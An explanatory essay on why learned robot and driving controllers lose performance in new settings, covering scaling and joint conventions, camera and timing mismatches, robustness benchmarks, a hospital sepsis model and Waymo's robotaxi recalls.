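Correct scaling doesn't help if a measurement means something different from what it meant in training. Hugging Face's *MolmoAct2 Policy*, the documentation for running a 2026 robot model with the LeRobot software, describes a version of the model trained on data from small SO-100 and SO-101 arms, with joint angles recorded in an older convention. Newer LeRobot software measures the shoulder joint in the opposite direction and shifts the zero points of the shoulder and elbow by 90 degrees. Without a correction, the arm "may move in the wrong direction".

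Hugging Face has built the correction into a converted copy of the model, but anyone who converts or fine-tunes the original has to add it. The two versions have nearly the same name, and adding the correction to the converted copy would reverse the shoulder a second time.

Cameras are harder to check because the software identifies them by name. This version of MolmoAct2 takes images named "cam0" (the primary view) and "cam1" (the secondary view). If a robot's cameras have other names, the user supplies a list that maps them to these two. Hugging Face's examples assign either a side camera or a wrist camera to the second name. The program can check that an image has arrived under the right name, but the name doesn't specify the camera's height, angle or lens.

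Even small differences in camera angle can matter. If a camera looking straight down at a table from 1 m is tilted by 5 degrees and the controller still relies on the old angle, an object appears about 9 cm from its true position, roughly the full opening of a common robot gripper. A network may cope with this if its training data included many camera positions, but data from a single fixed camera wouldn't have trained it to.

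When Physical Intelligence (2025) released its π0 model, it warned that versions for ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot, might be "quite sensitive to overall robot setup", though it had run them on a new ALOHA station. Versions trained on DROID, a dataset with varied tasks and surroundings, worked in new environments at several universities. The company's evidence for this is mostly demonstration videos, which show that transfer is possible but not how often it fails.

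A command's meaning also depends on time. In openpi, the standard form of the single Franka arm uses joint angles, in radians, 20 times a second, while the DROID form uses joint velocities 15 times a second. The first seven outputs control the same joints in both, but 0.5 means a joint angle in the standard form and a joint velocity in the DROID form.

Even when commands mean the same thing on two robots, the rate at which they are sent can differ. Physical Intelligence's ARX arms run at 50 commands a second. A sequence of positions recorded at that rate takes two and a half times as long when played back at 20 a second, and a sequence recorded at 20 runs two and a half times too fast at 50. The arm follows the same path through space in each case, but the forces on a full cup of coffee it was carrying would be very different.

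Delay makes the loop less tolerant of other errors. Return to the controller that closes a fraction *k* of the remaining distance at each step, and suppose each command now uses the measurement from one step earlier:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *k e*ₙ₋₁

Here *e* is the remaining distance. With *k* = 0.6, the error swings back and forth but shrinks by about 23 percent per step, so the robot still settles. If the robot also doubles every command, *k* becomes 1.2 and the swings grow by about 10 percent per step. Without the delay, doubling the command would be harmless, because the error would shrink to a fifth of its size at each step. An engineer who tested the new scaling and the new delay separately would pass both, but the robot would be unstable with both changes.

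Simulated tests also have timing assumptions. Hugging Face found that waiting 10 steps before starting a task in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, did not always give the scene enough time to come to rest and could lower the measured success rate. Hugging Face waits 50 steps for its published results. A team that copied the model but used the shorter wait might blame the model for a lower success rate.

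### The simulated world and the objective

The constants and conventions are at least available for inspection. The assumptions about physics that training puts into the weights are not.

In reinforcement learning, a network improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Model-free reinforcement learning needs no equations for the machine, only a reward and a definition of the possible measurements and commands, which is convenient when the physics is hard to write down. But the network still adapts to the physics of the simulator or machine it practises on. If the simulated tyres always have a friction coefficient of 0.7, a network that brakes at the last safe moment earns the best reward, and training never penalises it for braking that late on a wet road.

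Engineers often vary friction, mass and delay at random during simulation to make the policy more tolerant of variation. They have to choose the ranges, so the assumption that friction equals 0.7 becomes an assumption that it stays between, say, 0.4 and 0.9. This is a much better assumption, and it is easier to pass on because the engineers had to write down both limits.

In their overview, Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee about how a machine will behave when it is controlled by model-free reinforcement learning. Several other methods they cover can support guarantees of stability or safety, under their own conditions. One estimates a machine's physics as a weighted sum of functions that the engineer picks in advance, and gives a margin of uncertainty. If those functions are unsuitable, the margin is too narrow.

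Controllers that learn from recorded demonstrations depend on physics in the same way. If skilled drivers on dry roads start braking 40 m before a junction, their choice reflects the grip of the tyres, but a network trained to copy them may learn only the distance.

The objective also reflects a particular deployment. Suppose a warehouse robot is trained to minimise travel time, with a penalty of 20 seconds for each collision. A shortcut that saves 2 seconds is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is below 10 percent. This may be acceptable among cardboard boxes. If the owner later lets people walk on the same floor, the robot will keep taking the shortcut at the same odds and still perform well by its original objective.

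### Misleading cues

Training rewards a controller for using anything that predicts the right action, even if it has nothing to do with the reason for that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example. A network learns to drive from a human's recordings, and its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can score well on the recordings by braking when the light is on and ignoring pedestrians in the road. When the network drives, no human presses the pedal, so the light doesn't come on before the network needs to brake.

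They found a similar effect when they gave networks the previous action as an extra input, which helped on recorded data but could make the resulting controller worse. A cue like the dashboard light fails as soon as the network takes control, so any closed-loop test would expose it. Cues in the surroundings are more dangerous for reuse. If every stop line in the training city happens to be next to a tall kerb, a network that relies on the kerb can drive there for years without failing, then fail in a city where the kerbs are flat.

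### Why the network raises no error

Ariane 5's software stopped because a number was too large to fit in 16 bits. A neural network normally doesn't stop when an input falls outside its training data. It is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and it can compute an output for practically any input of the right shape, whether or not similar inputs occurred in training.

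The output is often plausible too. Suppose a small network has learned braking distances on a dry road for speeds up to 19 m/s, and the correct distance at 19 m/s is about 26 m. Many networks are built from functions that continue in a straight line outside the training data. If this one extends its last slope, it gives 51 m at 28 m/s. The correct distance is 57 m, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A network built from functions that level off might stay near 26 m. Both networks could match the training data closely, and neither would produce an error message at 28 m/s. The 6 m error would be hard to spot in a log.

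Physical Intelligence supplies a script for testing openpi without a robot. The script generates a random observation and runs the model on it, which is a sensible way to check that the software is installed correctly. The test also shows that the software can turn meaningless input into a robot command without raising an exception.

The software around a network does raise some errors. In openpi, training stops if the statistics file is missing. OpenTau, a software library for robot models, has a check for inputs that never vary in training. Their standard deviation is almost zero, so dividing by it could produce values around 100 million. OpenTau divides by 1 instead and logs a warning if such an input later changes, listing outdated statistics as a likely cause. A speed of 28 m/s would not trigger this warning, because speed did vary in the training data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs in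 general requires a separate component.

A silent error isn't always worse than a reported one, as the shutdowns on Ariane 5 showed, but it gives nobody a reason to check whether the controller is still operating under conditions covered by its training.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Choosing the model with the best test score may not catch these problems. D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, explained why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the original setting. These models may behave differently in other settings, but testers can't use their scores to choose between them.

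A simple case shows how. A car has two measurements of its speed, one from the wheels and one from satellite navigation. On dry roads they agree, so the estimate

*v̂* = *a* × *v*wheel + (1 − *a*) × *v*satellite

is equally accurate for every value of *a*. Training might settle on any of them, depending on the random numbers it started from. On ice, the wheels lock while the car slides at 20 m/s. The wheel measurement falls to 0 and the satellite measurement stays at 20. A model with *a* = 1 gives a speed of 0, one with *a* = 0.5 gives 10, and one with *a* = 0 gives the correct 20. More test data from dry roads would never separate them, however much of it the engineers collected.

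D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in real models for images, language and medicine. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting point, then compared them on the usual test and on "stress tests" under changed conditions. In one experiment, models that assessed eye disease from photographs scored similarly on camera types used in training, but their scores varied more on a camera type absent from training.

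None of these models controlled a machine, so the experiments did not measure how large the effect is in a feedback loop. Feedback might correct a small difference between two models or amplify it. Still, evidence that one trained network worked in a new place does not automatically apply to a retrained version, even if the code, data and test score are the same.

### What gets lost between teams

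Often the people who train a model know its assumptions, but the people who deploy it never hear of them. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studied this in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021). They interviewed practitioners about problems caused by incorrect assumptions, sorted the examples into categories, and used a survey to ask how important each kind of missing information was. They distinguished three roles: data scientists, who train the model; software engineers, who build it into a product; and operations staff, who run it.

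The largest category concerned the trained model, including missing test data and missing descriptions of its inputs and outputs. People in the three roles also disagreed about which information was important, which helps explain why it goes missing. A data scientist may leave out a detail that seems trivial for training the model, and the engineer who needs it may not know it exists.

A larger interview study, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), covered 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. It found that teams had difficulty agreeing on requirements, exchanging data and integrating the model, and traced most of these difficulties to communication, documentation, engineering and process. Both studies cover machine learning products in general and rely on people's recollections. They are good evidence of the kinds of mismatch that occur,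 but weak evidence of how often one leads to a dangerous command.

Users of open robot models run into the same difficulty. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user who wanted to run Physical Intelligence's π0.5 base model outside LeRobot wrote that the released files did not seem to include its scaling statistics, and asked whether those of a fine-tuned version would be a reasonable substitute for testing. The publisher of another copy, *pi05 base pytorch*, added a fine-tuned version's statistics so that the software would run the base model. The publisher deliberately did this to provide an example that should score zero, and warns in the model card that the score does not measure the original model's ability. The software accepted the borrowed statistics because it required only that a statistics file be present.

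Lewis and colleagues proposed machine-readable descriptions, so that a program could compare what a model needs with what a deployment provides. These would work for much of what a learned controller depends on, such as its scaling constants, joint conventions, camera positions and command rate. They would not cover a cue like the tall kerb, because the team that trained the network doesn't know the network relies on it.

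## How much do learned controllers lose in a new setting?

Researchers can change one condition, run the controller again and count the extra failures, even though nobody can list everything a trained network depends on. In published tests, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of the controller's success, depending on what changed, how much it changed, and whether training had covered the change.

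### Robot arms on slightly altered tasks

Many tests of robot arms are based on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks mentioned earlier, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Leading models complete more than 90 percent of these tasks, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start. A high score therefore mainly shows that a model can repeat what it practised.

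Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task, moving the objects further. Once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 completed some tasks at distances up to about 0.4 units. The arm typically reached for the old location. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still made the grasping motion. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement.

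*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a better method, and UniVLA is designed to work across different robot bodies.

| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
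| Camera moved | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Different lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Different background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but that describes only some of them. Some turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, as a knock might. Others moved it up to twice as far away or swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene, which an installer would surely notice. The camera row averages the results across all of these changes.

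A second camera can also hide how much performance a controller loses when the first is moved. OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera on the robot's wrist and another facing the scene. After the scene camera moved, a version without the wrist camera completed only 16.8 percent of tasks, compared with 59.7 percent for the full version. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blanks out the wrist image in its tests of moved cameras. A robot without a wrist camera will probably perform closer to the lower figure.

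The good scores for reworded instructions are misleading too. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero and the arm often reached for the original object. The model coped with new wording largely because the wording had little effect on it.

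Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs per combination on OpenVLA-OFT. Suppose one change leaves 80 percent of the original success and another leaves 70 percent. If their effects were independent, 56 percent would remain when both occurred. In general, independence would mean

*s*₁₁ = *s*₁₀ × *s*₀₁ / *s*₀₀

where *s*₀₀ is the success rate with no change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ are the rates with one change each, and *s*₁₁ is the rate with both. The measured success with both changes was consistently lower than this. An engineer who tests a new camera position and a new starting pose separately will therefore tend to overestimate how well the robot copes with both.

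### Newer models lose less, but in different places

Fei and colleagues turned their tests into a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, and results on it have improved quickly. The original OpenVLA completed 15.6 percent of the altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03 percent for a newer model, ABot-M0, which completed 96.75 percent of the unaltered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for its own model.

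These totals combine very different results. The ΔWAM model completed 96.2 percent of the tasks in which the arm started in another pose, but only 60.9 percent of those with a moved camera. FlowMem, the model in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), completed 88.4 percent with a moved camera and about 37 percent with a new starting pose. Which one is better depends on whether the next robot will have its camera in a different place or its arm in a different pose. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen overall but completed only 9.8 percent of the tasks with a moved camera.

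Small differences in the totals mean little. According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), the official procedure runs each altered task only once. It also adds a tag such as "table 1" to the instruction in every category except reworded instructions, so the other categories also change the wording slightly. Published totals for π0.5 differ by about one point between the ΔWAM and *Decoupling the Declarative* comparisons.

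Moving a camera or a bottle changes what the robot sees. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, also interfered with the robot's measurements of its own position and with its commands. They tested seven models on 22 changes at three strengths, for 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent.

Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, leaving on average a third of each model's original success rate. Noise in the measured position of the hand left 39 percent, and delayed commands left 48 percent. For all seven models, losing some commands did less harm than delaying them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a one-step delay made a feedback loop much less tolerant of other errors.

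Motion blur affected the models very differently. π0.5 kept 67 percent of its original success rate with mild blur, 36 percent with medium blur and 0.5 percent with strong blur, so a test with mild blur would have given little indication of the near-total failure under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at all three strengths. Because its loss didn't grow with the blur, it may have some other cause, perhaps in the test set-up. Chen and colleagues' comparisons between changes are therefore probably more reliable than the absolute losses they report.

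### Driving in another city

A driving controller's new city can differ from its old one in road layout, traffic rules and the side of the road people drive on, all at once. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to copy human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston. They then tested it in closed loop, with the network driving the vehicles in nine-second scenes of simulated Singapore traffic.

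The vehicles reached their goals in 42.25 percent of cases. A network trained in the same way on 3,200 Singapore scenes reached 55.49 percent, so the change of city accounts for roughly 13 points. Most of the failures would probably have happened anyway because there was so little training data. In one scene from the opposite test, a network trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in Boston and caused a head-on collision.

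Wang and colleagues then gave the Boston network a map of Singapore, with its speed limits and traffic density, and trained it in simulation against copies of itself. Success rose to between 87 and 94 percent without any recordings of Singapore drivers. Failures in which a vehicle left the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 percent. The same kind of training on Boston's roads helped much less, which suggests that the network had mainly lacked training on Singapore's road layout.

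Other studies compare a planner's intended path with the one a human driver took, without letting the planner move the car. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner called SparseDrive, trained only on Boston data, was off by 0.61 m on average in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have led to a collision rose from 0.01 percent to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent. *RoCA* (2025), however, reports an error of only 0.54 m for SparseDrive on the same move from Boston to Singapore. Differences in training and scoring between studies can evidently affect the error as much as a new city does, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

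Geographic distance poorly predicts how much performance a planner will lose in a new city. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) fine-tuned a planner on some cities and tested it on a city left out of the training. The benefit of fine-tuning carried over almost completely between Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but only partly to Singapore. Las Vegas is thousands of kilometres from Boston and Pittsburgh, but all three cities share a driving side and many road conventions.

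The best evidence that a change of driving side need not matter comes from *TerraZero* (2026), whose policy learned by practising in simulation instead of copying human drivers. On a scale of how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic, a version trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 in Singapore, and a version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The US version also showed no loss of safety. The developers conclude that the policy follows the lanes it is given instead of keeping to a fixed side. They credit random variation in how the simulated vehicles moved and rewards for progress along the road.

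This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, because their network had copied people who drove on the right. But practice alone doesn't explain TerraZero's success, since Wang and colleagues' network practised in Boston and still fell well short in Singapore. The variety of the practice may matter more. A realism score can also miss a drop in success rate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Boston and Singapore networks differed by 13 points in success rate but only 0.02 in realism.

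### Do varied training and adaptation remove assumptions?

Random variation during training reduces performance if the controller can't tell which machine it is on. Suppose the braking controller from earlier is trained on friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.9. At 20 m/s, a car needs 51 m to stop at 0.4 and 23 m at 0.9. A controller that can't tell the difference has to start braking at 51 m every time. One that could estimate the grip as it drove could brake later on a road with more grip.

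In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built a controller of this adaptive kind for drones with four rotors. They generated 1,000 simulated drones with different weights, sizes and motors, and trained a separate network to fly each one. Then they trained a single small network, with 2,084 adjustable numbers, to imitate all 1,000 networks. This network has a memory of recent measurements and commands, so it can adjust to each drone based on how the drone responds. A simple formula applied to that memory predicted about 95 percent of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio between simulated drones.

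Eschmann and colleagues flew the network on 10 real drones weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining it. The drones flew a figure of eight at 5.5 seconds per loop, with typical errors between 0.17 and 0.29 m. On the Crazyflie, a small research drone, the error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a network trained specifically for that model. The network also recovered after the researchers hit a drone hard enough to tip it by more than 90 degrees. This is strong evidence that one learned controller can work on many machines with little loss, although a few loops per drone are not enough to estimate how often it would crash.

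Some changes outside the training range did no obvious harm. The simulated drones used in training all had four identical propellers, but a real drone flew well with a mix of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers. Other changes reduced accuracy. Training covered thrust-to-weight ratios up to 5, and on a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12, the network stayed in control but made substantial errors in height. When Eschmann and colleagues limited that drone's ratio to 5, it followed its path very well.

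Some of the real drones also bobbed slowly up and down. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and they suspect the network relies too heavily on velocity to identify the kind of drone it is flying. Adaptation lets the network fly a wider range of drones without being given their weight in advance, but it also makes the network more dependent on prompt velocity readings.

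An adaptive car would have a similar weakness. It can estimate grip only for the road it has already driven on, and gentle braking may reveal little about the maximum grip. If it drives from dry asphalt onto a patch of ice, the estimate will be wrong just when the car needs it.

More varied data had a similar effect on robot arms. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with altered scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so the gain shows that the model learned to handle the kinds of change that process generates. It is weaker evidence about other kinds.

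Results are mixed for large models trained on many robots. In Chen and colleagues' tests, π0.5, which has unusually diverse training data, kept the largest share of its original success, at 65 percent. UniVLA, designed for many robot bodies, kept the smallest, at 50 percent. OpenVLA was also trained on many robots, and it almost never succeeded once Fei and colleagues moved the camera. Training on many robots therefore doesn't by itself protect a model from a moved camera. These tests don't measure how well such a model would transfer to a new robot body, because they used versions already adapted to LIBERO's simulated arm.

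### A sepsis model in different hospitals

The same problem occurs when hospitals share a prediction model. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Doctors and nurses decide how to respond to its alerts, so it isn't a controller. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the model's coefficients as static, so the model did not adjust to local patients.

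Independent evaluations, including one that Andrew Wong and others published in 2021, found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a model that was useful in some places was no better than guessing in others.

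One suspected reason was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions could partly reflect their judgement, much as the driving network described earlier could rely on the dashboard brake light.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can be retrained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with the first version running silently in parallel. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had retrained the new version before using it, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from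 a better model.

After retraining, an alert threshold from one hospital still would not have suited another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a threshold of 37 and the University of Michigan needed 14. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more alerts with Michigan's. Even at its own threshold, only a quarter of the patients flagged at Emory had sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

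### Which changes cost most, and what an average leaves out

For most of the robot models, changes in position, such as a moved camera, arm or target, usually hurt performance more than changes in appearance, such as new lighting or a new tabletop. The original OpenVLA, however, failed at almost everything. In driving, the road layout and the side of the road used by traffic mattered most. These rankings partly depend on how far the testers moved things, and the newer models show that training can greatly reduce the loss from a particular change. A controller's score on the changes expected in the new deployment is therefore more useful for choosing one than its total score.

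A success rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. In Wang and colleagues' driving tests, the Boston network failed in 57.7 percent of cases in Singapore, and the Singapore network failed in 63.3 percent of cases in Boston. But the Singapore network had collisions nearly three times as often, in 11.2 percent of cases compared with 3.9 percent for the Boston network. In many of the other failures, the vehicle ran out of time.

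Tests can also overstate a controller's reliability when they include too few of the conditions it handles badly. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines reliability as an average over the conditions a controller will meet. Suppose a controller succeeds 99.9 percent of the time on dry roads and 50 percent on ice. If 1 percent of the test runs are on ice and the rest are on dry roads, it scores 99.4 percent. In a town where 20 percent of journeys are on ice, it would succeed only about 90 percent of the time.

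Even with the right mix, finding rare failures requires many runs. Jiang and Yang note that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give a success rate of 100 percent, but with very different levels of confidence. If each run has the same chance of failure *p*, the probability of *n* safe runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate consistent with the results at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is about 26 percent after 10 safe runs and 1.5 percent after 200.

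A tester would need about 30,000 runs without a dangerous failure, all drawn from the conditions of the new deployment, to support a claim that such failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks, and the best models fail more than a tenth of them. A tester can use such a benchmark to rule out a controller for a robot with a movable camera, but not to establish that dangerous failures are rare.

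## What have robotaxis shown about moving one driving system to new cities and roads?

Robotaxi fleets have a much longer record than any benchmark, and it comes from real roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest fleet in the United States and runs one driving system in more than ten cities. Waymo (2024) reported that its cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024. The total had passed 100 million by July 2025 and was growing by about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

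When a company decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means a software update, often one it has already installed. The reports are the best public record of what went wrong, but Waymo writes them, and in several it left the field for the cause blank.

A recall that follows an expansion may happen because the system doesn't suit its new surroundings, because the software always had a gap that took a lot of driving to expose, or because an update introduced a fault. Each cause should produce a different pattern of failures. If an assumption held in the old city but fails in the new one, the same software version should go wrong only in the new one. An old gap should cause failures wherever the triggering situation occurs, more often as mileage grows. A faulty update should cause failures in both old and new cities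 from its release date onwards.

Fleets encounter rare situations more often when they drive more miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week meets a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about every five weeks. Fifty test cars driving a combined 20,000 miles a week would meet it about once in ten years.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

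Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and then drive on to clear the path. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

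On this account, the feature that moved the car was old, and it went wrong because engineers updated another part of the system. The feature depended on the predictions it received, much as Ariane's alignment function depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

The cars may also have had an older weakness. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, which suggests that some cars had done so before the rate rose. NHTSA had also judged from the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

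The update did not end the violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, on a dry road in Austin, a Waymo correctly stopped for a bus. It then prompted the assistant, who was in Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car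 drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

Waymo's update had stopped its cars from prioritizing clearing the way, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. If many of the later incidents resembled this one, the update may have fixed the fault it targeted, but we can't tell from one incident whether they did. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

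The reports from Austin and Atlanta also don't show that those cities were unusually difficult. The Austin bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district with such cameras will document more violations than one without them. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by location and how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus. The number of encounters, broken down by city and software release, would help distinguish a local problem from a faulty update, which a count of citations can't do.

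### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The car's software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed and kept going. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it was recalling 3,791 vehicles because they could do the same on other fast roads.

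The sensors worked correctly here, and the error was in the response. Slowing down is sensible for most water on a road, because most of it is shallow. A rule to slow down for all water might cause no trouble for years in a dry city, then fail in a Texas flash flood. The failure would then come from assuming that water on the road is shallow, which was true in the old setting but not in the new one.

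But Waymo reported production dates back to March 2022 and didn't name a release that introduced the problem, which is equally consistent with a long-standing gap. It's unclear from the report whether Waymo had considered deep water and judged it too unlikely in its earlier cities, or had never considered it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, so it protects a car only if the controls and the map identify the flood before the car gets there. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so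 the restrictions had apparently missed some floods.

### Closed freeway lanes

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

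In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Of all the recalls, this one looks most like the result of a new setting, though what changed was the type of road, not the city. Moving into an empty lane is often a good way to avoid a hazard on an ordinary street, but on a freeway the lane may be empty because a crew has closed it.

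That is only a plausible reconstruction. Waymo's cars had been on California's freeways for about six months before the Bay Area entries, so the software may have had a gap that took months to appear. Waymo didn't attribute the entries to a particular release, but an update could still have contributed.

The 13 entries are also weaker evidence than 13 unrelated failures would be, because they happened on only three dates. If all 13 were independent, the random error on the count would be √13, about 3.6, or 28 percent. If only the three dates were independent, with one, five and seven entries, the error would be √(1² + 5² + 7²), about 8.7, or 67 percent. Cars with the same software tend to fail in groups when they meet the same closure, so a fleet's failure rate is less certain than it would be if each failure were independent.

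By 29 June, Waymo had updated all its driverless vehicles to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none led to a collision or injury.

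The last three incidents happened even though Waymo had narrowed its cars' operating conditions on 6 November to keep them out of closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. That same day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service across the country. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet.

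There were thirteen entries in 38 days during the spring and eleven in 40 days during the autumn, after the June update. The fleet had grown by then, and Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, so the similar counts don't necessarily mean that the update achieved little. Nobody can calculate how much it helped without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period. The autumn incidents could mean that the update was incomplete, that a later release weakened it, or that the cars met closures of a kind it didn't cover.

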